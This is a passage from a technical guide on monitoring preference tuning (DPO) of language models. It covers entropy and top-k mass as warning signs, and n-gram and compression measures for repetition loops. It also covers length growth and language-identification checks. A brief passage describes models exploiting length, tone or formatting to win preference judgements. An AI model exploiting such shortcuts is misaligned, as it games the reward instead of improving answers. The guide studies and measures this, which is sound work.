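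Ren and Sutherland found that the tracked responses lost probability faster during DPO after longer supervised fine-tuning, which they attribute to a more peaked starting distribution. This is consistent with Tunstall and colleagues' finding that long DPO runs hurt Zephyr-7B if fine-tuning had lasted more than one epoch.

Ren and Sutherland tested whether weakening the squeezing effect improves outputs. They fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, to make the rejected tokens less unlikely. The top tokens then gained less probability during DPO. Before DPO, this model lost slightly more comparisons than it won against a model fine-tuned only on the chosen responses. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of them according to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku.

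The remedy was less effective on Pythia-410M. Mouiche and Bahi found that it reduced the fall in unrelated responses from 27.6 to 20.3 but barely changed the fall in chosen responses, which went from 11.9 to 12.2. The higher win rates also don't prove that squeezing caused the harm, because fine-tuning on twice as many responses changes the model in other ways.

### From a confident token to a repeated phrase

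Squeezing could plausibly lead to loops by strengthening the model's tendency to repeat phrases. If each token of a ten-token phrase has a 0.80 probability of being repeated, the whole phrase repeats about 11% of the time. If training raises each probability to 0.95, the whole phrase repeats about 60% of the time.

There is little direct evidence for this link. Ren and Sutherland show two examples of degenerate output and report that such responses were less common with their modified fine-tuning, but they give no counts. They excluded degenerate responses from their win-rate comparisons, which still covered nearly all of the 1,000 test prompts, so these failures were probably rare in both models. They also measured the rise in top-token probability on stored responses, which rarely contain the repeated phrases that would start a loop.

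A confident model doesn't necessarily repeat phrases within an answer. It may write the same fluent or correct answer every time. Whether it loops depends on which tokens it gives high probability after a phrase has already appeared, so the squeezing effect may cause repetition but doesn't measure it.

### Entropy and mass over ten tokens

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. To compute it over the $k$ most likely tokens, an engineer first adds up their probabilities, which gives the top-k mass $M_k$, and then divides each probability by this total:

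$$M_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i, \qquad H_k = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_i}{M_k} \log_2 \frac{p_i}{M_k}$$

With ten tokens, $H_{10}$ runs from 0 bits, when one token holds all the probability, to 3.32 bits, when all ten are equally likely. Without the division by $M_k$, $H_k$ would also depend on the total probability of the top $k$ tokens, as three invented distributions show.

| Probabilities of the top ten tokens | Top-10 mass | Entropy with division | Entropy without division |
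|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked: one at 0.90, nine at 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Flat: ten at 0.06 | 0.60 | 3.32 | 2.44 |
| Flatter: ten at 0.03 | 0.30 | 3.32 | 1.52 |

Between the second and third rows, probability moves out of the top ten tokens and the full distribution becomes more random. Entropy computed without dividing the top-ten probabilities by their sum falls from 2.44 to 1.52, which looks like growing confidence. With the division, entropy stays at 3.32 and only the top-ten mass changes.

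Shi and colleagues computed entropy over the ten most likely tokens, using logarithms to base 2. Their formula doesn't show whether they first divided the ten probabilities by their sum. A footnote gives the highest possible entropy as 1, which doesn't match either calculation unless they rescaled the result. The shape of their curves is therefore more informative than the values, and a threshold from one codebase may mean something different in another.

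### Generated text and stored text

Both numbers depend on which text the model is evaluated on. Shi and colleagues describe them as properties of the model's outputs, whereas TRL's DPO trainer logs entropy computed on the stored responses. Ren and Sutherland's top-token sum is also computed on fixed pairs, so an offline run can track it without generating text.

If a model writes 200 ordinary tokens with an average entropy of 1.5 bits, then loops for 800 tokens at 0.02 bits, its average over the response is 0.32 bits. The same model might still average 1.5 bits on a stored response, where nothing repeats. Measuring entropy on generated text can therefore reveal a loop that lowers KL and leaves every fixed-pair metric unchanged.

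Long responses can distort the average. If 19 answers of 200 tokens average 1.5 bits per token and one 2,000-token response stuck in a loop averages 0.02, the mean over all tokens is 0.99 bits, which could be mistaken for a general rise in the model's confidence. Averaging within each response first gives an overall mean of 1.43 bits, and sorting the responses by entropy puts the looping one at the bottom. With either average, teams should compute entropy from the model's unmodified probabilities, because temperature and sampling cut-offs change the distribution.

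### The two warning patterns

In the experiments described under reward margins, Shi and colleagues looked for signs that the falling likelihood of chosen responses had become harmful. With DPO and IPO, entropy over the top ten tokens rose and then began to fall, often when win probability peaked. But with the hinge loss on UltraFeedback and the 7B model, entropy kept rising while the probability mass on the top ten tokens shrank, and quality could still decline.

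In their explanation of the first pattern, tokens typical of the chosen responses start out more probable than the alternatives. As these tokens lose probability, the alternatives catch up and entropy rises. If training continues, the alternatives overtake them and begin to dominate. The table shows this process at one invented position with three possible tokens.

| Stage | Token typical of chosen responses | Alternative | Third token | Entropy (bits) |
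|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| Middle | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.37 |
| Late | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.16 |

The first and last rows have the same entropy but different most likely tokens, so entropy alone can't distinguish a healthy start from a later failure. A fall after a rise is more informative, but it doesn't show whether the new most likely token is worse. In the runs by Shi and colleagues, the variety of phrases across different prompts kept growing after entropy began to fall. They take this to mean that the model had begun to include irrelevant or nonsensical tokens.

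Squeezing alone would not produce the early rise in entropy, since it makes a peaked distribution more peaked from the first update. The two accounts may describe different stages of training or different text. Shi and colleagues started from larger, instruction-tuned models, trained for at most one epoch and measured the models' own outputs. Ren and Sutherland trained small models for several epochs and scored stored responses.

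The second pattern suggests randomness because the probability lost by the top ten tokens goes to thousands of less likely ones. When the top ten hold 0.995 of the probability mass, a 200-token answer generated with plain sampling contains on average one token from outside the top ten. At 0.98, it contains four. Some of these tokens may belong to another language. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work that links flat distributions to mixed-language text, but they did not count language switches in their own outputs.

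The sampling settings make the random-token explanation less certain. The temperature was 0.5, which squares the probabilities before normalising them, and the top-p cut-off was 0.75. In the flat distribution with ten tokens at 0.06, if 1,000 others shared the remaining 0.40 equally, the temperature alone would give the top ten 99.6% of the probability. Tokens from the tail would rarely appear in the answers that the reward model scored, so the shrinking mass may have accompanied the decline without causing it.

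### The turn as a stopping rule

Shi and colleagues suggest stopping a run once entropy falls below a threshold, but they did not test this rule or propose a threshold value. Their results support the claim that the entropy turn often happens at about the same time as the fall in quality, which is narrower than their abstract's description of the indicators as "reliable signs of declining performance". They report no typical lead time, so the turn does not meet the first condition for a useful warning, which is to come before quality falls.

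Recognising the turn also takes time. Shi and colleagues checked their runs every 50 steps. A team that checks as often and waits for three lower readings in a row to rule out noise will stop 150 steps after the peak. The delay may not matter if the team has saved earlier checkpoints to go back and compare. It can then use the turn to choose which checkpoints to evaluate, which takes little effort because measuring entropy requires generated text but no judge.

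Random variation can hide a small turn in entropy or create a false one. Suppose average entropy varies between responses with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. The difference between two checks then has a standard error of 0.10 bits with 50 independent prompts per check, or 0.034 bits with 433. Reusing the same prompts should reduce this error. Shi and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often entropy turns in a run that ends well.

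The paper's other experiments give more support to falling entropy as an indicator than to shrinking top-10 probability mass. With the 35B model on the in-house dataset, entropy fell after about 500 steps in the DPO and IPO runs with the largest likelihood gaps, and win probability declined too. With the 7B model on the same data, entropy fell but later rose again, and win probability improved with it, so stopping at the first fall can be a mistake. The top-10 mass did not shrink with either model on this dataset, nor in the IPO runs on UltraFeedback with an added likelihood term. The evidence for shrinking mass as an indicator therefore comes mainly from the hinge-loss runs with one model and one dataset.

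Mouiche and Bahi (2026) found evidence that DPO can concentrate probability on the top tokens, but they did not test the stopping rule. They did not compare top-10 entropy with win rate during training, and a rise in the top tokens' probability does not show when quality starts to fall.

### When low entropy is healthy

Many good answers leave little choice about the next word. When asked where Dakar is on the map, one of Shi and colleagues' high-likelihood models answered "Senegal", while a model with a middling likelihood wrote two sentences. Their word-overlap score favoured the short answer, but higher likelihood also went with better factual recall when GPT-4o judged the answers. A model that is certain of a correct one-word answer has an entropy close to zero. Entropy can be similarly low when a model closes a bracket in code or copies a name from the prompt.

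High entropy can be just as appropriate. Shi and colleagues mention a request for a random number between 0 and 10. If each of the 11 numbers is a single token, an ideal model gives each a probability of 1/11. Its top-10 entropy is then at its maximum, and its top-10 mass is only 0.91. Both values would look alarming if the prompt asked for a fact.

The right amount of variety therefore depends on the task. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, make this comparison explicit. They measure the probability that two independent draws from the same distribution match, which for a single token is

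$$C(p) = \sum_i p_i^2$$

The ratio is the model's value divided by that of the human responses it should resemble. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means that it varies too much. For whole responses, the value is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt.

Before fine-tuning, three of the four models tested on survey questions varied too little, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, and the models with ratios below 1 varied too much. Supervised fine-tuning on human responses moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. A fall in entropy can therefore be an improvement for a model that starts out too varied.

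Skobelev and colleagues review work showing that the effect of preference tuning on variety differs between tasks and models, though they did not run preference tuning themselves. One study found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change variety in instruction following. In another, some model families lost most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO. Measuring entropy on each type of prompt before DPO starts makes it possible to tell which stage caused a drop found later.

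## Repetition, length and n-gram statistics

A team can look for repetition loops directly by counting repeated text in samples from a checkpoint. This requires neither a judge nor access to the model's probabilities. KL divergence and entropy are less direct signs of a loop, since one may add little to the KL divergence and low entropy is also normal in a short factual answer.

### Counting repetition within one output

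An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. The repeated n-gram share is the fraction of an output's n-grams that have already appeared earlier in it:

$$\text{repeated share} = 1 - \frac{\text{distinct n-grams}}{\text{all n-grams}}$$

Suppose a model writes "the answer is" four times, and each word is one token. The output has 12 tokens and therefore 10 trigrams (n-grams with $n = 3$). Only three are distinct ("the answer is", "answer is the" and "is the answer"), so the repeated share is $1 - 3/10 = 0.7$.

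Small values of $n$ give high shares even for good prose, because words such as "the" recur often. With larger values, the share mainly reflects verbatim copying. *One Byte, One Token* (2026), which describes adapting a 27-billion-parameter model to process text byte by byte, uses 8-grams. A sample can count as clean there only if its repeated share is at most 0.03, and a share of 0.10 or more counts as a failure.

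The repeated 8-gram share can be low when a loop begins late, because the varied text before the loop also counts toward the total. If a model writes 1,000 varied tokens and then repeats a ten-token phrase 50 times, the share is only 0.32. The longest repeated suffix is more sensitive here. It is the longest stretch at the end of an output that also occurs earlier in the output, with overlaps allowed. It is 490 tokens long in this case and 9 in the 12-token example. If the model stops looping and finishes normally, the suffix is short again, so it is worth computing both measures.

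Compression offers another test, since repetitive text takes up much less space when compressed. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, compress each response with the standard zlib library and compute

$$1 - \frac{\text{compressed bytes}}{\text{raw bytes}}$$

One method flags a response as looping when compression shrinks it by more than 85%. It needs no tokeniser and works in any language, but it is slow to detect loops that start late in a long response. If 30,000 characters of ordinary text compress to 40% of their size, a loop after them must run for about 50,000 characters before the method flags it. Scoring the last few thousand characters separately solves this.

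The simplest measure is the share of outputs that hit the token limit. It catches any failure to stop, with or without repetition, but it also counts good answers that needed more tokens. In Li and colleagues' tests of the released Qwen3-4B on English mathematics problems, 6.7% of responses ran out of tokens without looping and only 0.1% looped, so truncation was almost never a sign of looping.

Published loop rates are hard to compare because they combine these measures in different ways.

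| Work | An output counts as a failure if it |
|---|---|
| *One Byte, One Token* | reaches the limit, or has a repeated 8-gram share of at least 0.10, or repeats whole sentences at least twice |
| *DharmaOCR* | reaches the limit and also contains repeated text |
| Li and colleagues | reaches the limit or has a compression score above 0.85 |

Li and colleagues also had a judge model reclassify 170 failures as either looping or reaching the length limit, without seeing the automatic labels. Its labels matched the automatic ones in 89.4% of cases, and agreement corrected for chance was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.52). The total failure rate is therefore more reliable than the breakdown into the two types.

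### Sameness across outputs

A model can also repeat itself by giving many prompts the same answer. To detect this, an engineer pools the outputs for different prompts and calculates distinct-n, the number of distinct n-grams divided by the total. Distinct-n equals 1 minus the repeated share for a single output, but the two can differ widely for a pool. Three hypothetical models, each writing 100 outputs of 100 tokens, illustrate the difference.

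| Behaviour | Repeated trigram share within an output | Distinct-3 across outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The same fluent answer to every prompt | 0 | 0.01 |
| A different ten-token loop for each prompt | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Random words | 0 | 1.00 |

The random words get the best possible value in both columns, so high diversity is not evidence that the text makes sense, though it rules out some failures.

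Distinct-n also falls as the amount of text grows, because a language has a limited stock of common words and phrases. A standard correction divides the number of distinct n-grams by the number expected from random draws. For single tokens, with $N$ distinct tokens among $C$ in total and a vocabulary of $V$, the expectation-adjusted value is

$$\frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

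With a vocabulary of 50,000 equally likely tokens, 1,000 random draws contain about 990 distinct tokens and 100,000 draws contain about 43,200. The uncorrected ratio of distinct to total tokens therefore falls from 0.99 to 0.43, even though the same process produced both samples. The corrected value is 1 for both. The correction is approximate because it assumes that all tokens are equally common, which is far from true of real words. Comparing the same number of tokens from each checkpoint is a useful second check.

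Shi and colleagues averaged the adjusted measure over n-grams of one to five tokens. Diversity across outputs and win probability rose together early in training, but diversity kept rising after quality began to fall. The runs with the lowest chosen likelihoods were typically the most diverse throughout. A fall in distinct-n is still a reason to look for stock answers, but a rise doesn't show that answers are improving, so it needs to be read alongside a quality measure.

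### Shared end tokens in the DPO loss

Preference tuning can cause loops by changing when a model stops. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* suggests that DPO leads to repetitive or abrupt endings when it pushes the probability of the same formatting and termination tokens up in chosen responses and down in rejected ones. Meta's engineers therefore excluded these tokens from the DPO loss.

The conflict is clearest for the end-of-sequence token. The pushes on a shared opening cancel, but the end tokens follow different text, so the pushes on them can differ in size. As in the squeezing calculation, each push changes the token's logit in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability.

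Suppose the model gives the end token a probability of 0.99 after the chosen response and 0.60 after the rejected one. The upward push is proportional to 0.01 and the downward push to 0.40. If the model treats the two endings as similar, training discourages stopping on balance, and the model may carry on by repeating itself. If the probabilities are reversed, training encourages stopping on balance, perhaps before the answer is complete. The same conflict could produce both symptoms that Meta's engineers saw.

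Masking removes this pressure, but if the training log applies the same mask, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities no longer include the end token and won't show a change in stopping behaviour. Meta's added likelihood term, which according to the report maintains the desired formatting, may help keep endings stable. An engineer can check whether they are stable by recording the end token's probability after complete held-out responses and comparing it with the share of samples that hit the limit.

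### Loops as rejected responses

Preference tuning can also reduce looping if the rejected responses contain loops. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of this. It trained five models of 3 to 7 billion parameters to transcribe images of documents, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. A model that loops keeps generating text until it reaches the 8,192-token limit, which also slows other requests on the same server.

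After supervised fine-tuning, Cardoso and colleagues collected transcriptions of 23,726 pages from four models and added the correct transcription of each page. A judge model scored the five candidates for each page. From about 237,000 possible pairs, they kept 49,170, deliberately retaining looping outputs as rejected responses. The next table converts their failure rates into page counts for a separate test set of 496 pages. The table's score, between 0 and 1, measures how closely a transcription matches the correct text.

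| Model | Looping pages before DPO | Looping pages after DPO | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 5 | 2 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 8 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 | 5 | 0.904 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 7 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 80 | 20 | 0.640 | 0.654 |

Looping fell in all five models. The largest relative reduction, 87.6%, was a drop of seven pages, and Gemma accounts for most of the total improvement. For olmOCR-2-7B, a second table in the paper implies three looping pages after DPO instead of two. Accuracy held steady or rose slightly in four models but dropped in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loops, because many of the other pairs taught the models to prefer more accurate transcriptions.

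Even so, the models had not seen the test pages, so they had learned something more general than avoiding the particular loops in the training data. Earlier work also found less repetition after DPO. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) reports a significant reduction in a 29-billion-parameter model trained on about 7,000 pairs, measured on requests that tended to trigger loops. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) used rejected responses with 2, 4, 8 and 16 repetitions. In that study, DPO reduced all three kinds of repetition examined, while a presence penalty, a decoding setting that discourages tokens the model has already used, helped with only one.

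*One Byte, One Token* reports a bad result from the same remedy. The developers sampled 61,600 responses from their model with its decoding guard switched off, so that loops would appear in full. They then paired clean samples with the most repetitive ones and ran 140 steps of length-normalised DPO.

| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Failed samples | 11.9% | 7.7% |
| Correct on 300 GSM8K problems | 97.7% | 80.7% |
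| Mean output length (tokens) | 1,198 | 3,681 |

The developers' target measure improved by about a third, but the model's score in school mathematics fell by 17 percentage points and its outputs tripled in length. Fine-tuning on the clean samples before DPO restored performance. In another attempt, with only 218 pairs, the model ranked 37.5% of pairs correctly and repetition increased.

Training against loops may be safer in transcription, because the page determines what the model should write and how long the output should be. Reasoning tasks don't fix the length of the output, and repeating an intermediate result can be part of sound reasoning. Whatever the task, a team can't use the loop rate as its only measure of success.

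### Loops before and after reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning sometimes introduces the repetition loops that preference tuning later has to remove. The untuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B looped on 3 of Cardoso and colleagues' test pages, and the fine-tuned version looped on 16.

Li and colleagues studied the same problem in online reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 43,218 worked mathematics solutions in six languages, then trained it further with PPO. At each stage they sampled 16 answers to each of 70 competition problems, with a limit of 24,576 tokens. The table shows averages over Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian.

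| Stage | Responses that did not finish properly |
|---|---|
| Released model | 4.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 21.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.3% or 0.5%, depending on the reward |

Looping caused nearly all of the rise in unfinished responses after fine-tuning. It grew by 26 percentage points in Arabic but by only 6 in Spanish, while the share of unfinished English responses fell from 6.8% to 3.2%. Testing only in English would have made termination appear to improve. The loss on held-out solutions had levelled off by the tested checkpoint, so it didn't reveal the problem either. An 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar rise, from 5.8% to 18.2%.

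During reinforcement learning, responses that looped earned no reward for correctness because they never reached a final answer, and a separate penalty discouraged very long responses. Both versions of the reward nearly eliminated unfinished responses, but this did not make the model solve more problems. With the reward that also counted language, the share of answers that were correct, complete and in the requested language stayed at 60%, while the share of complete but wrong answers in that language rose from 18% to 39%. Wrong answers use fewer tokens than loops and someone can check them, but a confident wrong answer is also easier to believe. Li and colleagues ran each configuration once and studied one model family, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

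### Answers that grow longer

Most length growth under DPO involves no repetition loop. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on two public datasets in which people slightly preferred longer responses. Chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in HH-RLHF, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. After DPO, the models wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of the training data, and lower $\beta$ led to longer answers.

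On HH-RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch, which was also when win rate peaked. Length and KL divergence kept rising after that. Park and colleagues suspect that part of the early gain in win rate came from their judge, GPT-4, being biased towards longer answers.

To investigate the cause, they measured how well a response's length predicts its implicit reward. On the stored responses, length explained little or nothing. On responses that the trained models wrote themselves, it explained 30–46% of the variance. Rafailov and colleagues repeated the second measurement across model sizes, using the regression

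$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \epsilon$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $\gamma$ is the average gain per token and $\epsilon$ is the remainder. As noted earlier, length explained more for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter ones.

This relationship is partly arithmetic. On a model's own samples, the left-hand side averages to the reverse KL, which tends to grow with length, so longer samples tend to have higher implicit rewards even if the model has learned no preference for length. This arithmetic doesn't apply to stored responses, which may explain part of the contrast that Park and colleagues found. The doubling of answer length is stronger evidence that DPO exaggerates a small preference for length in the data.

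Across Shi and colleagues' checkpoints, average output length did not correlate significantly with the likelihood of chosen responses at either 7 billion parameters ($r = -0.11$) or 35 billion ($r = 0.20$), so a team can't infer one from the other.

Mean length alone does not show whether all answers have grown or a few have failed to stop. If 95 answers have 200 tokens and five run to a limit of 2,048, the mean is 292, the same as if every answer had grown from 200 tokens by almost half. Logging the median and the share of truncated outputs distinguishes the two cases, because the median stays at 200 when only the five answers grow.

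### Why a length correction did not stop over-optimisation

Park and colleagues' remedy adds the difference in length to the margin $m$ inside the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(m + \alpha\left(|y_w| - |y_l|\right)\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer starts with a weight of $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$ instead of 0.5. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the starting weight is 0.73. The model learns less from pairs where length might explain the preference and more from pairs where the shorter response was preferred. The loss on these pairs also starts at 0.31 and 1.31 respectively, instead of 0.693, so the usual check on the starting loss no longer applies.

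The correction kept answers close to their original length. Win rates were up to 20% higher on HH-RLHF and 15% higher on the summaries than those of standard runs with the same average answer length. Over two epochs on HH-RLHF, the corrected run kept improving and ended with a higher win rate than the standard run, at less than 40% of the KL divergence.

Rafailov and colleagues then tested the correction on summarisation over a range of KL divergences. Win rate still rose and then fell, and they thought the correction might have worsened the decline. At low KL, the corrected model did worse than the standard one.

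A likely reason is that the correction only changes how large a margin each stored pair needs. It doesn't limit the probability of responses outside the dataset, and a model that can't exploit length may exploit another simple feature, such as tone or formatting. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may not prevent this. The same limitation applies to later methods aimed at verbosity. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports 10–40% shorter outputs and better benchmark results, but shorter answers or a flat length curve alone don't show that over-optimisation has stopped.

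### False alarms

Some good answers repeat a lot of text. Code is the most common case, because programs reuse the same imports, brackets and function calls. Scoring code blocks separately and comparing them with the reference model's code for the same prompts shows whether the repetition appeared during tuning.

The column separators and rows of dashes in tables raise n-gram counts. Removing these marks before counting repeats of complete rows gives a fairer result, because a real loop in a table usually produces the same row again and again.

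In poems and songs, a refrain returns after other lines, whereas a loop usually repeats back to back and never ends. A rule that requires several consecutive repetitions and a missing end token will not flag most refrains. It will also miss outputs that loop for a while and then recover, so a person should review those instead of counting them as failures.

Quoted text can look even more like a loop. Suppose a user asks for a correction to a 200-token passage, and the model prints the original followed by a version with one word changed. The repeated trigram share is 0.49, although the answer is what the user wanted. Ignoring the first two copies of any passage from the prompt fixes this and still detects a model that repeats a phrase from the prompt fifty times.

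### Repetition that the counts miss

Exact matching can miss repetition when each repeat differs slightly. Suppose a model writes "now let us check case 1", then repeats the sentence for case 2, case 3 and so on, using six tokens each time. Every 8-gram contains at least one case number, so no 8-gram recurs and the repeated share is 0. For trigrams, the share approaches 0.5. Computing the share for both short and long n-grams, or first replacing all numbers with a placeholder, reveals the loop.

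N-gram statistics can miss paraphrased repetition, because a model may repeat a conclusion ten times in different words without reusing any long n-gram. An embedding model, which maps sentences with similar meanings to nearby vectors, can flag outputs with many sentences that are close in meaning. Legal and mathematical writing often contains similar sentences for good reasons, so a person or a judge model should read the flagged outputs.

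Stock openings barely affect either kind of measure. If 100 answers of 200 tokens all begin with the same five-token compliment, it adds no repetition within any answer and lowers distinct-3 across the answers by only about 0.015. The share of outputs with the most common five-token opening, however, is 100%.

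## How language identification detects unintended switching

Repetition and length counts can miss a fluent answer in the wrong language. To detect one, a monitor has to compare the answer's language with the language the prompt called for. Language identification tools determine the answer's language. They work well on whole paragraphs in widely used languages, but many unintended switches last only a line or a word.

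### Character patterns, scripts and word lists

The most common tools classify text by its character n-grams (short runs of characters). The German word "nicht", for example, contains the runs "nic", "ich" and "cht". According to *OpenLID-v3* (2026), classifiers built with the fastText library have become the de facto standard for sorting large text collections. Such a classifier learns a vector for each run, averages the vectors over the text and converts the average into a probability for each language it was trained on. For *GlotLID*, Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023) trained one on 1,832 languages, using runs of two to five characters.

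Most users keep only the language with the highest probability, so the classifier assigns a language even to text unlike anything in its training data. GlotLID's training data for Cherokee did not include the Cherokee script. Sentences in that script received nearly even probabilities across several other scripts, and some were labelled as Mandarin. A confidence threshold reduces such errors by returning "undetermined" when no language's probability is high enough. On translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a threshold of 0.5 cut GlotLID's average false positive rate from 0.15% to 0.07%, but it also lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.750 to 0.734.

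Averaging also hides short switches. Ten English words in a 200-word German answer barely change the average, so the label stays German.

A script check looks at individual characters instead, using Unicode, the character-encoding standard that records which script each character belongs to. The check can list every word with a character from outside the expected script, or return only "mixed" or "consistent", as the Tibetan check in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does. A script check finds a single Ukrainian word in a Korean answer but can't separate languages that share a script, so a Tibetan check would pass text in Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan.

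Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TLPO*, inspected 10,937 detections from their script-based detector and found nine false alarms. They consider missed errors practically impossible because Unicode assigns scripts unambiguously. This holds for characters from another script, but the detector could still miss a Persian word in an Arabic answer because the two languages share a script.

Word lists can catch some of what the other tools miss. The Language Confusion Benchmark, introduced by Marchisio, Ko and colleagues in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, searches answers in six languages with non-Latin scripts for English dictionary words and returns the matches. This search would work badly for German, in which "die", "hat" and "war" are also everyday words. For languages in the Latin script, the benchmark looks only for characters from other scripts, so it misses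 an English word in a Spanish answer.

### Scoring one mixed answer at three levels

A model can answer entirely in the wrong language, switch for a line or insert single foreign words. A response-level pass rate is the share of answers for which a classifier, run once on the whole text, returns the expected language. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) reports the corresponding error rate. Marchisio and colleagues define the other two rates as

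$$\text{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{WPR} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|}$$

Here $R$ is the set of all responses, $E_L$ the responses with at least one line in the wrong language and $E_W$ those with at least one wrong word. The line-level pass rate (LPR) is the share of responses in which every line is in the right language. The word-level pass rate (WPR) leaves out responses that failed at line level.

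Suppose a model answers a Russian prompt with five lines of 20 words each. The fourth line is entirely in English, and the fifth contains the English word "however".

| Level | What the check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 79 of 100 words are Russian, so the label is very likely Russian | Pass |
| Line | One line is English | Fail |
| Word | The answer has already failed at line level | Not counted |

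Without the fourth line, the answer would pass at response and line level and fail at word level.

The word-level pass rate (WPR) leaves out responses that fail the line-level check, so it can rise as the answers get worse. If ten of 100 answers contain a stray English word, the line-level pass rate (LPR) is 100% and WPR is 90%. If the same ten answers later switch to English for a whole line, LPR falls to 90% and WPR rises to 100%. The benchmark's combined score, the harmonic mean of the two rates, is 94.7% in both cases. Their product is easier to interpret because it equals the share of answers with neither kind of error, which is 90% in both cases.

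Other papers use the same abbreviations for different quantities. Choo and colleagues define WPR as the share of words in the target language, while *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of tokens. The Russian answer has a WPR of 79% when counted in words. Lee and colleagues also define LPR as the share of sentences with at least 90% of their tokens in the target language. If each line is one sentence and each word one token, the answer has an LPR of 80%, because the line with "however" passes. Pass rates with the same name may therefore not be comparable across papers.

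If a single line in the wrong language makes an answer fail, the pass rate also depends on answer length. If each line has a 0.5% chance of being in the wrong language, about 5% of ten-line answers contain a switched line, compared with about 10% of twenty-line answers. Preference tuning can double the length of answers, so the pass rate can fall even if the rate of switching per line hasn't changed. Also logging the share of switched lines separates the two effects. The Language Confusion Benchmark avoids much of this problem by generating at most 100 tokens per prompt, but it therefore misses switches that begin later.

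### Preparing the text

Code, formulas and web addresses contain many English words and Latin letters in any language, so a monitor should remove them before scoring. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, describes a simple procedure:

1. Divide each conversation into the problem, the model's reasoning and its final answer.
2. Remove LaTeX and code blocks from each part.
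3. Run a fastText classifier on each part separately.
4. Check whether all three labels match.

Mistral used the result as a small reward during training, but an engineer can use the same steps for monitoring. Scoring the parts separately matters because reasoning is often much longer than the answer. If 2,000 words of English reasoning precede a 100-word French answer, a single label for the whole text would be English, even if the user sees only the French answer.

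A single language label for the whole reasoning or the whole answer can still miss a line in another language. *Think Natively* (Zhang, Liang et al., 2025) applies a stricter test with langdetect, an older tool that can return several languages for one text. To pass, langdetect must find only the input language in both the reasoning and the answer.

Language detectors need separate rules for names and quotations. The detector built by Choo and colleagues ignores units, email addresses, function names and words that begin with a capital letter. Marchisio and colleagues also left capitalised words out of their English list, and removed prompts about topics such as American national parks because good answers would contain English names. However, ignoring capitalised words also hides English headings in title case. To handle quotations, an engineer can remove passages from the response that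 also appear in the prompt, because the model may have good reason to repeat them in the original language.

After this cleaning, some lines will be too short to classify. Marchisio and colleagues applied fastText only to lines of more than four words. *Language Identification via Compositional Data Analysis* (2026) uses a new classifier for six languages to show how strongly accuracy can depend on length.

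| Length of text | All six languages | Dutch | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 characters | 84.0% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 50 to 150 characters | 95.6% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Over 150 characters | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A five-word line often has fewer than 50 characters, and a tool that covers hundreds of languages has more possible wrong labels than one that covers fewer. Joining neighbouring short lines gives the classifier more text but can hide a one-line switch. Text that is still too short should count as undetermined, not as a pass. A rise in the undetermined share is also worth investigating, because garbled text may receive low confidence.

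The language of single words is even harder to identify. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025), a classifier was only 80% accurate on very short outputs, even though a label counted as correct if it matched any word in a mixed output. Language models are not a reliable replacement, since those tested in *Are Language Models Borrowing-Blind?* (2025) had F1 scores below 0.70 in every setting when asked to identify loanwords.

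### Deciding which language to expect

An engineer should record the expected language of each test prompt before generating any answers. A workable rule is to expect the language the user explicitly requests, as in "reply in Turkish". If there is no such request, the expected language is that of the user's own instruction, even if the text pasted below it is in another language.

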